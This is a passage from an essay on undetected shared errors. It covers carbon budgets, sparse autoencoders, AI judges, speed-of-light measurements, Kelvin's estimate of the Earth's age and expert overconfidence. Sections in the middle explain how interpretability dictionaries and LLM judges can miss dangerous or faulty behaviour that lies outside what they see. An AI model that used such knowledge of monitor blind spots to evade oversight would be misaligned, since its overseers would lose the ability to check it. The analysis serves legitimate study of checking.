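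From 1959 to 2025 the remainder averaged 0.6 billion tonnes a year, or about 40 billion tonnes in total, which is more than three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. Random yearly errors would tend to cancel over such a long period. A consistent bias in at least one of the estimates, or a missing process, is more likely, but the remainder does not show which.

A remainder of zero would not show that the entries were right, either. If the ocean figure were 1 billion tonnes too low and the land figure 1 billion too high, these errors would cancel and the remainder would still be 0.5. The previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, introduced corrections to three of the five main estimates, those for land-use emissions, ocean uptake and land uptake. The remainder can reveal errors only if the land estimate is made independently of the others. If researchers calculated the land's share as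 whatever was left over, the budget would balance every year no matter what they had missed.

A known total limits the size of an unexplained remainder but not its importance. If a chemist has identified 99.9% of a tablet by weight, the remaining 0.1% could still be a fatal dose of poison.

### Unexplained activity in language models

Researchers who study language models can record the numbers a model computes at a given layer, so they too have a known total. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a dictionary of patterns and reconstructs the model's activity at each moment from a few of them. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to something meaningful, such as a topic or a grammatical feature. Researchers often score a dictionary by *variance explained*, the share of the variation in activity that it reproduces.

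*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that the share of variance explained can be a very misleading score. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, caused by a few huge values that can be much the same whatever text the model reads. Outside that direction, the dictionaries left 33% of the variance unexplained.

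If *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and the dictionary reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − *w*).

For Qwen, the total unexplained share is about 0.037% and 1 − *w* is about 0.11%, so the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is 33%. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, this share ranged from 12% to 33%. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside that direction fell by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models.

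Errors also offset each other here, since several patterns can each reproduce part of the dominant direction while their other contributions cancel out. The sum is then accurate although the individual patterns are largely arbitrary. When Delisle and Tan retrained their GPT-2 dictionary from a different random start, about 47 of the 50 most important patterns had no counterpart in the new one. Both dictionaries could therefore account for nearly all of the model's activity without agreeing on its most important parts.

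A dictionary can explain a large share of the variance in a model's activity even if the model has learned nothing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports dictionaries that explain 94% to 96% of the variance in two models. In a smaller model, dictionaries explained about the same share of activity before the model was trained as afterward.

The unexplained part can strongly affect what a model does. Some methods for tracing a model's computations put whatever the dictionary missed into "error nodes". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, including these leftovers allows one kind of simplified model to match the original exactly on a given prompt. In another method, removing error nodes from the model's main pathway severely disrupted the model. A rarely active pattern that controlled a dangerous behaviour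 could contribute almost nothing to the total variance, so even a dictionary that leaves only a tiny remainder in every direction might omit it.

### Evidence that no checker receives

An error can also go undetected because the evidence of it is somewhere the checkers never look. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant what it would cost to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and said they did not contain enough information to answer. An AI judge read the answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

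Kumar and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets. The same judge, with the same instructions, assessed each item with and without the material the answer was supposed to respect. In one test, three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flagged and the share of sound claims it accepted. Guessing would score 0.5.

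| | Lowest of three judges | Highest of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| Claim and source document | 0.775 | 0.795 |

The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two performed almost the same when neither could see the document. Three judges are too few to show that no judge could do better, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A judge with more background knowledge might recognise more false claims. But without seeing the document, it would still have to guess what it contained, as would any number of similar judges.

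Before scoring, the researchers also classified 49 kinds of error by where the evidence for them lay. On average, seeing the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points when the evidence lay entirely outside the answer, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence lay entirely inside. The overall pattern is less secure than these averages suggest, because the correlation fell just below the threshold the researchers had set in advance when two sets of translations were left out.

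Most of the theory's more detailed numerical predictions failed, and only 32 of the 81 predictions tested met their thresholds. The main comparison is much firmer, since the document helped all three judges and helped on claims from all eleven collections.

Missing evidence can also lead judges to raise false objections. In another test, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the user's instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%. After the judge's feedback, the model met 90 requirements it had previously missed but failed 331 it had previously met. In a smaller follow-up, a judge that saw the request but not its detailed requirements did nearly as much damage.

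These results suggest a way to look for blind spots even when nobody knows the right answers:

1. List the material that went into the work, such as instructions, instruments, raw data, code and records of abandoned runs.
2. List what each checker receives, and cross off anything that at least one of them sees.
3. For whatever remains, ask what could have gone wrong there without leaving a trace in anything the checkers saw.
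4. Give the missing material to some of the checkers and see whether their verdicts change.

For a paper reporting an experiment, the third step might produce a table like this.

| Error | Trace in the paper? | Trace in the paper, code and data? | Trace if checkers also see every run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable statistical test | yes | yes | yes |
| Two columns of data swapped | no | yes | yes |
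| Thirteen failed attempts left out | no | no | yes |
| Sensor that always reads 5% too high | no | no | no |

Only a comparison with another instrument would expose the faulty sensor.

Listing files and instruments is easier than imagining every possible error, and an unexamined file can be worth opening even if nobody suspects a particular problem. But checkers may not be able to use a file they are given. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge assess summaries of long documents, seeing the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. A judge given the wrong document did worse than with no document, raising about 21 false objections per sound answer instead of 12.

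The list of materials can also be incomplete. For example, people will include the traffic records for a nearby road only if they suspect that vibration disturbs an instrument.

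## Disagreement with people and methods outside the field

A laboratory can't tell from its own records that an instrument always reads slightly low, but the readings can conflict with those of people who need the same quantity for another purpose. In the 1930s physicists settled on a value for the speed of light that was too low. People who were guiding bombers and drawing maps noticed the error.

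### How radar exposed an error in the speed of light

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, reviewed published measurements of the physical constants and recommended values to use. In 1929 he put the speed of light at 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second. The modern value is 299,792.458, which is within his stated error. The measurements Isaac lists show that physicists moved away from the right answer over the next twelve years.

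| Year | Who | Method | Speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | electrically modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | radio waves in a metal cavity | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | modulated light over several kilometres | 299,796 ± 2 |
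| 1949 | Aslakson | radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | modulated light over several kilometres | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1941 Birge combined eight results, including the first four in the table, and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light. That value differs from the true speed by more than four times the stated error.

A radar set sends out a pulse, times its return and multiplies half that time by the speed of light. With Birge's value, every distance came out too short by about one part in 18,000, or 5.5 metres at 100 kilometres and 22 metres at 400. A fixed delay in the electronics would have caused the same error at every distance, so the growth of the error with distance was a clue to its cause. During the war, engineers working on Oboe, a British system for bombing targets that crews could not see, found systematic discrepancies and largely removed them by using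 299,787.6 km/s instead.

Carl Aslakson, an American surveyor, met the same problem while adapting Shoran, a US bombing system, to measure distances between ground stations. Aslakson (1980) recalls in *The Aftermath of War* that the gap between radar and ground surveys grew steadily with distance, but he hesitated to blame the accepted speed. Other faults kept turning up. For instance, an engineer discovered that the readings changed when people walked around the parked aircraft, because reflected waves interfered with the direct ones.

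*The Velocity of Light*, a later review by Aslakson, gives two more reasons why radar researchers were slow to speak up. First, they had derived their own corrections for the air's effect on radio waves, and a mistake in those could also have produced an error that grew with distance. Second, surveyors usually quoted an accuracy of one part in 25,000 for their ground distances, so the discrepancy was barely larger than the error they allowed for. Their surveys were probably accurate to about one part in 200,000 over 100 miles, and understating this helped to hide the physicists' error.

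After rechecking his equipment and calculations, Aslakson calculated the speed that would fit the known distances and got 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair had separately analysed a similar discrepancy for the Army Map Service, and that her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s. Both relied on Shoran distances, so her analysis could reveal a mistake in his arithmetic but not a fault in the radar.

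Laboratory work also supported the new value. NPL's *Louis Essen* dates Essen's first result, 16 km/s above the accepted value, to 1946. Physicists argued over the result for several years. One survey in 1951 chose a compromise between the old and new values. Another, using the data available in 1952, excluded every measurement before Aslakson's. A laser measurement in 1972 gave 299,792.4574 ± 0.0011 km/s, according to Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*.

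The new agreement was not fully independent either. Hydro International's *The Making of an Earth Measurer* describes Aslakson's methods as totally independent of Bergstrand's, but Aslakson had tried Essen's value on his own data before publishing and found that it fitted. He could in principle have stopped looking for errors then. The stronger reason to trust the new value is that much more precise measurements by other methods kept agreeing with it.

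### Agreement that is too close

The measurements from 1935 to 1941 themselves gave reason for suspicion, because they varied far less than their stated errors implied.

The *chi-squared statistic* tests this. For *n* measurements *x*ᵢ with standard errors σᵢ, first calculate their average, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

*x̄* = Σ(*x*ᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

Then add up the squared distances from that average, each measured in units of its own error:

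χ² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²/σᵢ².

If the errors are independent and correctly stated, χ² averages *n* − 1. Physicists routinely look for much larger values, which mean the measurements disagree by more than their errors allow. A much smaller value means they agree too well. The first four results in the table have a weighted average of 299,773.3.

| Measurement | Distance from average | Stated error | Contribution to χ² |
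|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson | +0.7 | 6 | 0.014 |
| Anderson, 1937 | −2.3 | 15 | 0.024 |
| Hüttel | −2.3 | 10 | 0.053 |
| Anderson, 1941 | +2.7 | 14 | 0.037 |

The total is about 0.13, where 3 would be typical. A total this small would occur by chance only about 1.2% of the time. The last four results in the earlier table give a total of 2.7, which is ordinary.

Birge noticed the problem in 1957. His eight results came from six investigators using four methods, yet on average they agreed twice as well as their stated errors implied. Their χ² was about 1.75, where 7 would be typical. If the stated errors were correct, a value that low or lower would occur about 3% of the time. Birge had expected different methods to have systematic errors of different sizes and in different directions.

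Experimenters may have overstated their errors, a harmless explanation that needs to be ruled out. Birge pointed out in a 1934 note, *The Velocity of Light*, that some published figures seemed to be outer limits of error rather than typical errors. If each stated error in the table above were really three standard errors, χ² would rise to 1.1, and a smaller value would occur by chance 23% of the time.

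The worrying explanation is that the measurements had part of their error in common. A common error moves all the results together, so it adds nothing to the scatter. If it makes up a share *r* of each measurement's variance (the square of its standard error), χ² averages (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*). For results that agree twice as well as expected, 1 − *r* is a quarter and *r* is three quarters. The error of the average is then larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

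√(*nr* + 1 − *r*),

which is 2.5 for eight equally precise results. Birge's ±4 would become ±10, and the true speed would be only 1.6 standard errors away.

But if the experimenters had overstated independent errors by a factor of two, Birge's ±4 should have been ±2. The same scatter is consistent with either figure. Excess agreement is therefore an indirect sign that the stated errors are wrong, but finding out whether the true uncertainty is smaller or larger requires looking at how the experimenters worked.

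An older set of results might have made Birge more suspicious. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, describes how he averaged five measurements from before 1907 and got 299,873 km/s. These also agreed well with each other, but they were nearly 100 km/s above the eight newer ones. A few physicists proposed that light was slowing down. Birge sensibly rejected that idea, but that meant at least one group of measurements was wrong, despite its internal agreement.

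### Stopping at the expected answer

Birge got his explanation from his colleague Ernest Lawrence, an experimental physicist. A new precision experiment usually has many faults and gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter looks for the faults "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

Suppose the true speed is 299,792, the accepted one is 299,776, and an apparatus has one fault that adds 20 and another that subtracts 16. Its first result is 299,796. The experimenter finds the fault that adds 20, corrects it and gets 299,776. The correction is right, but because the new result matches the accepted value, he publishes with the other fault still in place. Laboratories with different faults could all get results near 299,776 in this way, which would explain why using four methods gave so little protection.

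Birge's judgement may have contributed. He recommended 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from preliminary data, and changed neither number after seven more years of measurements. He divided the 1935 readings into a sharply peaked "good" set and a flatter "bad" one, and took the error of ±6 from the good set alone. With all the readings, the error is ±13.3, and the modern value is less than 1.5 standard errors away.

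Experimenters have to explain away some odd results, because some are faulty. The physicist Bol, who also used a metal cavity, got 299,789.3 ± 0.4, far from Essen's later 299,792.5. Aslakson reports that others blamed tarnish on the cavity's silver surface. There was a reason for this explanation that did not depend on liking Essen's answer, though it sounds like the sort of excuse Lawrence had in mind. Bol had measured at two frequencies, just enough to calculate the speed if the surface had no effect. Essen had measured at four, so he could detect a surface effect and correct for it.

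*Blind analysis* removes the temptation to stop checking once the expected answer appears. Somebody adds a secret number to the data, so the experimenters look for faults without knowing whether their result matches the accepted one. They finish all corrections before anyone removes the secret number.

Isaac describes an elaborate form of blinding at Fermilab, where physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each adding its own secret offset. They removed the offsets only when every group had finished, and corrected the clock only after they had compared results and decided to publish. The result, announced in 2021, was 4.2 standard errors from the theoretical prediction. Isaac took this as a sign of new physics, but in 2025 theorists revised the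 prediction using a different kind of calculation, and it now agrees with the experiment. The blinding had kept the experimenters from drifting towards a prediction that later changed.

Blinding protects only against bias towards a known answer. The OPERA team analysed its neutrino data blind, but a badly connected fibre still made the neutrinos appear to travel faster than light.

A related technique can deal with some disturbances that nobody has identified. Physicists who measured the gravitational pull between two gold spheres, each about a millimetre in radius, could not calculate the pull of every object moving outside the laboratory. They moved one sphere back and forth in a regular rhythm and looked for a pull with the same rhythm. Disturbances without that rhythm became random noise, which repeated readings average out. But a disturbance caused by the sphere's motion, such as a vibration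 in its support, would have the same rhythm and could still bias the result.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Outsiders can expose one error in a field while introducing another. In the mid-nineteenth century, many geologists treated the Earth's age as practically unlimited. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, objected that the Earth is losing heat and cannot have been doing so forever. In 1862 he calculated how long it had been cooling.

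He assumed that the Earth began as rock at a uniform temperature *T* above that of its surface, and that heat has since escaped only by conduction. Temperature rises with depth at a rate *G* near the surface, and this rate falls as the Earth cools. If κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, the age is

*t* = *T*²/(πκ*G*²).

Kelvin assumed an initial temperature of 7,000°F, a thermal diffusivity of 400 square feet per year and a temperature rise of 1°F for every 50 feet of depth, which gives an age for the Earth of just under 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years, and by 1897 he had narrowed it to 20 to 40 million.

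Kelvin was right that the Earth's age is finite and that physics could help find it. But the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, some 46 times his original estimate. Geologists who thought the rocks must have taken longer to form had good evidence against his figure, but they could not say what was wrong with his calculation.

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the weak assumption in 1895. If heat moves more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface, the interior keeps supplying heat to the outer rock, and the temperature gradient that Kelvin used can last for billions of years. Perry's argument had little effect at the time. The discovery of radioactivity a year later eventually gave geologists a way to date rocks directly.

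Other estimates had seemed to support Kelvin. He calculated that the Sun could have shone for only some tens of millions of years, assuming it had no lasting source of energy except gravity. In 1899 the geologist John Joly estimated the age of the oceans from their salt and got 80 to 90 million years. These methods had different faults, yet they all gave ages dozens of times too low. Lawrence's explanation may apply here too, since researchers by then knew roughly which estimates would be considered respectable.

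### Critics who were wrong, and critics who made the same mistake

In 1985 a group that included the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe accused palaeontologists of accepting a forgery. The fossil was the London specimen of *Archaeopteryx*, a feathered animal with features of both reptiles and birds. The critics thought somebody had spread a paste of ground limestone on a genuine reptile fossil and pressed modern feathers into the paste.

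Staff at London's Natural History Museum examined both halves of the split slab. Fine cracks running through the feathered areas matched on the two halves, as did small mineral growths. A forger could not have reproduced these in added paste, so the feathers were genuine. The critics had raised a possibility that palaeontologists might well have neglected, but specialists were able to test it and rule it out.

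Outsiders may share the field's error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, predicted progress in AI. The institute later calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened by mid-2025.

| What AI systems had achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
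|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Anyone who suspected the experts of exaggerating and shifted towards the superforecasters' view would have become less accurate. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI was improving in general, so they do not count as four separate failures. The two groups had also discussed their forecasts during the tournament, so they were not fully independent. Still, where everyone had underestimated the same trend, bringing in forecasters with a good record on other subjects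 did not correct the mistake.

### How much dissent should count

The weight given to an objection should depend on how much more likely it is if the field is wrong than if the field is right. Suppose a reader thinks a field's result has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a certain critic objects to 60% of wrong results and 20% of right ones. An objection from that critic multiplies the odds of error by 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. An objection from a critic who objects to everything multiplies the odds by one, so the reader can ignore it even if it is forceful.

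The radar discrepancies were strong evidence by this rule, because two separately developed radar systems would probably not have needed corrections in the same direction if the accepted speed of light had been right. The case that the *Archaeopteryx* fossil was forged was weaker, because people unfamiliar with fossils could easily find suspicious features in a genuine one.

Further critics add less evidence if they draw on the same source. Suppose a second critic repeats the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently, objecting with probability 0.6 if the field is wrong and 0.2 if it is right. Given that the first has objected, the second objects with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the field is wrong and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is right.

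| How the second critic decides | Odds of error multiplied by | Probability of error after both object |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 50% |
| Repeats the first critic half the time | 1.33 | 31% |
| Always repeats the first critic | 1 | 25% |

A lack of objections is also some evidence that a result is correct, provided the critics have examined it and could have noticed an error. If the first critic examines the result and doesn't object, the odds of error halve and its probability falls to about 5%.

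The hard part in practice is judging how often a critic would object to a correct result. A record of the critic's past objections helps if later evidence settled whether they were right. A critic from a distant field may have no such record, and people inside the field will be tempted to assume that outsiders object to everything.

How strongly agreement between experts supports a claim depends on more than their independence. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable when experts decide more autonomously. The proof treats autonomy as statistical independence and compares two groups whose members are equally likely to accept a hypothesis. Wright objects to a further assumption, that both groups are equally likely to agree when the hypothesis is true. More dependent experts agree more often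 overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement occurs when the hypothesis is false.

For example, take a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true and pairs of experts who each accept it half the time.

| Pair of experts | Both accept if true | Both accept if false | Chance it is true if both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent overall | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Dependent, extra agreement on falsehoods | 40% | 30% | 57% |
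| Dependent, extra agreement on truths | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Both dependent pairs agree 35% of the time, compared with 25% for the independent pair. One is less reliable than the independent pair and the other is more reliable, which can happen when its members explain good arguments to each other. Telling which case applies requires knowing how the experts reason.

Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because experts who use their own knowledge to criticise a claim are less likely to accept it in error. This works only if the experts differ, since identical experts would gain little by deciding separately, as with the panel of statistics readers.

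### Whether measurement can achieve more than coherence

A realist would like to check a measurement against the true value, but people can learn the true value only through measurements. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls this the problem of unknowability. The physicist Jesse DuMond, who helped take over Birge's work on the constants, concluded that consistency is "the only test" in the physical sciences.

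He and his successors therefore looked for inconsistencies, and this affected how they stated their errors. Widening every error to allow for unknown faults would be safer for someone who only wants a range containing the truth, but it would also hide conflicts. Birge's 299,776 ± 4 and Bergstrand's 299,796 ± 2 are 4.5 standard errors apart, so at least one is almost certainly wrong. If Birge had written ±20, his range would have included the true speed, but the two results would have been only one standard error apart and nobody would have had to investigate. Bokulich and Bocchi report that the constants community preferred narrow errors for this reason. Grégis accordingly interprets accuracy as something physicists achieve gradually by correcting errors.

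Isaac quotes the philosophers Bas van Fraassen, who describes measurement as "the continuation of theory construction", and Hasok Chang, who holds that the values of quantities "come into being" through measurement. Isaac takes this *coherentist* position to mean that measurements are good if they fit with each other and with theory, and that they need meet no further standard. He objects that measurements could meet this standard and still form one worldwide Zanzibar, agreeing only because they were checked against each other. He argues that experimenters can design measurements so that the world "pushes back" against their expectations.

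Isaac's main example is Aslakson's radar. Distances on the ground did not depend on Birge's value, and crews who used wrong distances would miss their targets. Isaac also stresses precision, meaning how closely repeated readings agree, because experimenters can assess it without relying on physical theory. Shoran's readings were consistent enough that its mismatch with ground surveys needed an explanation. Precision is not sufficient, though, since the 1935 measurement was wrong but won acceptance largely because of its precision.

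A coherentist can reply that Aslakson found a mismatch between two sets of measurements, radar distances and ground surveys, and removed it by changing a number. Isaac agrees that coherence played a part, but adds that physicists could not have removed the mismatch by agreeing among themselves.

The definition of the metre illustrates the difference between what people can choose and what they cannot. Since 1983 the speed of light has been defined as exactly 299,792.458 km/s, and a metre is the distance light travels in the corresponding fraction of a second, so an experiment can no longer show that this number is wrong. If physicists had instead fixed the speed in 1941 at Birge's value of 299,776 km/s, the metre would have become about 0.05 millimetres longer, and every existing measuring tape would have been wrong by one part in 18,000. They could have chosen which number to correct, but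 radar and tape measurements would have disagreed until they corrected something.

This favours Isaac on the point most relevant to shared blind spots. Even if coherence is the only test available, a coherent set of measurements can be wrong, because results from the next instrument may not fit. Practical success can also mislead. Aslakson recalls that the first Shoran attack in Italy destroyed a bridge that many earlier raids had missed, but only because two calculation errors exactly cancelled. Later attacks missed until a British officer who understood surveying took over the calculations.

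### Seeing an assumption by contrast

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that people cannot find their deepest assumptions by examining their own theories, because they use those assumptions to do the examining. They can notice the assumptions only by contrast with something outside those theories. He therefore wanted scientists to develop theories that conflict with well-supported ones, and to take ideas from abandoned science or outside science if necessary.

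Feyerabend's best-known example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in water, which the botanist Robert Brown described in 1827. Under the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics that 19th-century physicists accepted, heat in water at a single temperature cannot keep anything moving. The jiggling violates this form of the law, but Feyerabend argued that nobody could have shown this by directly measuring the heat one particle exchanges with the water. Physicists needed a rival theory, in which heat is the random motion of molecules. Einstein used it in 1905 to predict how far the particles should drift, and Jean Perrin's experiments soon confirmed the prediction.

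Hidden errors can show up without a rival theory. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory decades before Einstein replaced it, and Aslakson needed only a radar set and a survey. Kelvin's case fits Feyerabend's argument for rival theories better. The geologists could see that 98 million years was too short, but it took Perry's alternative picture of the Earth's interior to reveal Kelvin's questionable assumption about how heat moves.

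One advantage of Feyerabend's advice over consulting outsiders is that people can follow it even when every available outsider shares their assumption. They can work out a theory they believe to be false and see what they start to question as a result. Most such theories will lead nowhere, and a group that invents its own rival theory may build the same assumption into it.

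## How often past agreement among experts turned out wrong

Someone who can't find an error in a result can still ask how often comparable results have turned out to contain one. Insurers use this kind of *base rate* when they set a new driver's premium from the claims of similar drivers. A base rate requires a record of past cases in which somebody eventually learned the truth, but it can be used without knowing what any error in the present result is or where it lies.

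### Physical constants and their stated errors

Physicists publish measurements with estimated errors, and later, more precise measurements have often shown that those estimates were too small. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had estimated.

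*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, measures how often later values fell outside an earlier measurement's 98% interval, which extends 2.3 stated errors in each direction. This share, called the *surprise index*, should be about 2%. Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement, reports that it was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, or about 21 misses instead of the expected six. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

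Physicists still did better than most people. When researchers ask experts or lay people for 98% intervals, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside them (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*).

A much larger survey covers more fields. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared each pair of measurements of the same quantity. If two laboratories report *x*₁ ± *u*₁ and *x*₂ ± *u*₂, their disagreement is

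*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

If errors followed a normal distribution and laboratories stated them correctly, *z* would exceed 5 less than once in a million comparisons.

| Measurements | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | *z* above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
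| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |

Medical researchers judged their errors about as well as physicists did. Physicists judged their errors less well for the fundamental constants than for ordinary particle measurements, although the constants matter more. Some disagreements came from plain blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

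In the comparisons between laboratories, nobody knew the expected answer or the other laboratories' results. Physicists usually know what to expect, and Bailey found that their measurements agreed better when published close together in time. He attributes this to expectations or common methods, and thinks physics would have even more large disagreements without the influence of expectations.

Like the chi-squared test, Bailey's method misses any error that both laboratories make. He describes one disturbance that could have gone undetected for this reason. For the first five years of CERN's LEP collider, nobody knew that current leaking from a nearby railway was changing the collider's magnetic field, which affected measurements of a particle called the Z boson. The experiments at LEP all used the same beam, so comparing them with each other could not have revealed the problem. Henrion and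 Fischhoff's comparisons with later values are more useful for finding shared errors, if the later measurements used different methods.

### Widening an interval to match the record

If stated errors have usually been too small, a reader can enlarge new ones to compensate. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposes doing so in three steps:

1. Collect old estimates for which a much better value now exists, and divide each one's actual error by its stated error.
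2. Fit a curve to these ratios. Shlyakhter assumes that the true uncertainty exceeds the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case, and uses a number *u* to describe how much it varies. If *u* is zero, the curve is the normal distribution.
3. Widen the new interval according to *u*.

He applied this to 340 pairs of old and new measurements from particle and nuclear physics. The old value differed from the new one by more than two stated errors in 15% to 30% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. A *u* of about 1 fitted best, which widens a 95% interval from 1.96 stated errors on each side to 3.8.

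In 1961, for example, the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 ± 0.000007, in the units that particle physicists use.

| | Electron mass |
|---|---|
| Usual 95% interval from 1961 | 0.510962 to 0.510990 |
| Widened 95% interval | 0.510949 to 0.511003 |
| Recommended value in 1990 | 0.510999 |

The 1990 value falls outside the usual interval but inside the widened one. Widening the interval around Birge's 1941 value for the speed of light by the same factor would not quite have been enough to include the correct value, because his was too low by 4.1 times its stated error.

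Forecast intervals need to be widened much more. For the United Nations' population projections and the US government's energy projections, *u* was about 3, so Shlyakhter's formula gives a 95% interval that extends about eight times the stated error on each side, which is too wide to be useful for many purposes.

There is some evidence that the pattern carries over to new cases. Forecasts of 1990 energy use made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 had almost the same distribution of errors relative to their stated ranges. The later forecasts were somewhat more accurate but also had narrower ranges. About 200 repeated measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio also resembled the physics data.

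Shlyakhter excluded any estimate that missed the truth by more than ten times its stated error, because he wanted to leave out major mistakes. Only 114 of the 164 countries in the population data remained. His widened intervals therefore allow for ordinary overconfidence but not for the worst errors, which matter most to anyone who needs an upper limit on how wrong an estimate could be.

### Two ways to allow for unknown unknowns in astronomy

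Astronomers have tried to build the possibility of unknown errors into their calculations. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compares two methods that cosmologists developed when different ways of measuring the expansion of the universe gave conflicting results.

Press's 1996 method treats each measurement as either right or completely wrong. A wrong measurement provides no information, so the calculation uses what people believed beforehand instead. With *N* measurements there are 2ᴺ combinations of right and wrong, and the final answer averages over all of them, weighted by probability. The method uses the same data to estimate the general chance that a measurement is right.

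Bernal and Peacock's 2018 method assumes that every measurement has some value, but that any of them may be biased and may have a stated error that is too small or too large. It estimates a shift and a rescaling for each measurement, and gives larger shifts more probability when the measurements conflict more.

Hatfield illustrates both alternatives with two measurements of the same quantity, +1 ± 0.5 and −1 ± 0.5. Standard statistics combines them into 0 ± 0.35, even though they clearly conflict, and gives a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁷ that the true value is more than 3 units from zero. Both alternatives make such values far more probable. Bernal and Peacock's method gives more probability than Press's to values around ±3, but Press's gives more to values further out because it allows for both measurements being worthless.

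In Hatfield's three case studies, the two methods typically doubled the main uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. The two methods usually differed by about a factor of ten. Press's original estimate of the expansion rate has held up well.

Neither method protects much against a shared blind spot, because agreement between equally biased measurements would look reassuring under both. Hatfield warns that the methods could still understate extreme possibilities if errors are correlated without anyone knowing.

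### When the argument for a low risk may be flawed

A calculated probability also depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider calculations that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the official safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider. The theory could be wrong, the model could misapply it, or somebody could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the proposition that the argument is sound, then

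P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

An expert's calculation gives only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise calculation that put the risk at one in a trillion would barely change the total.

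| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
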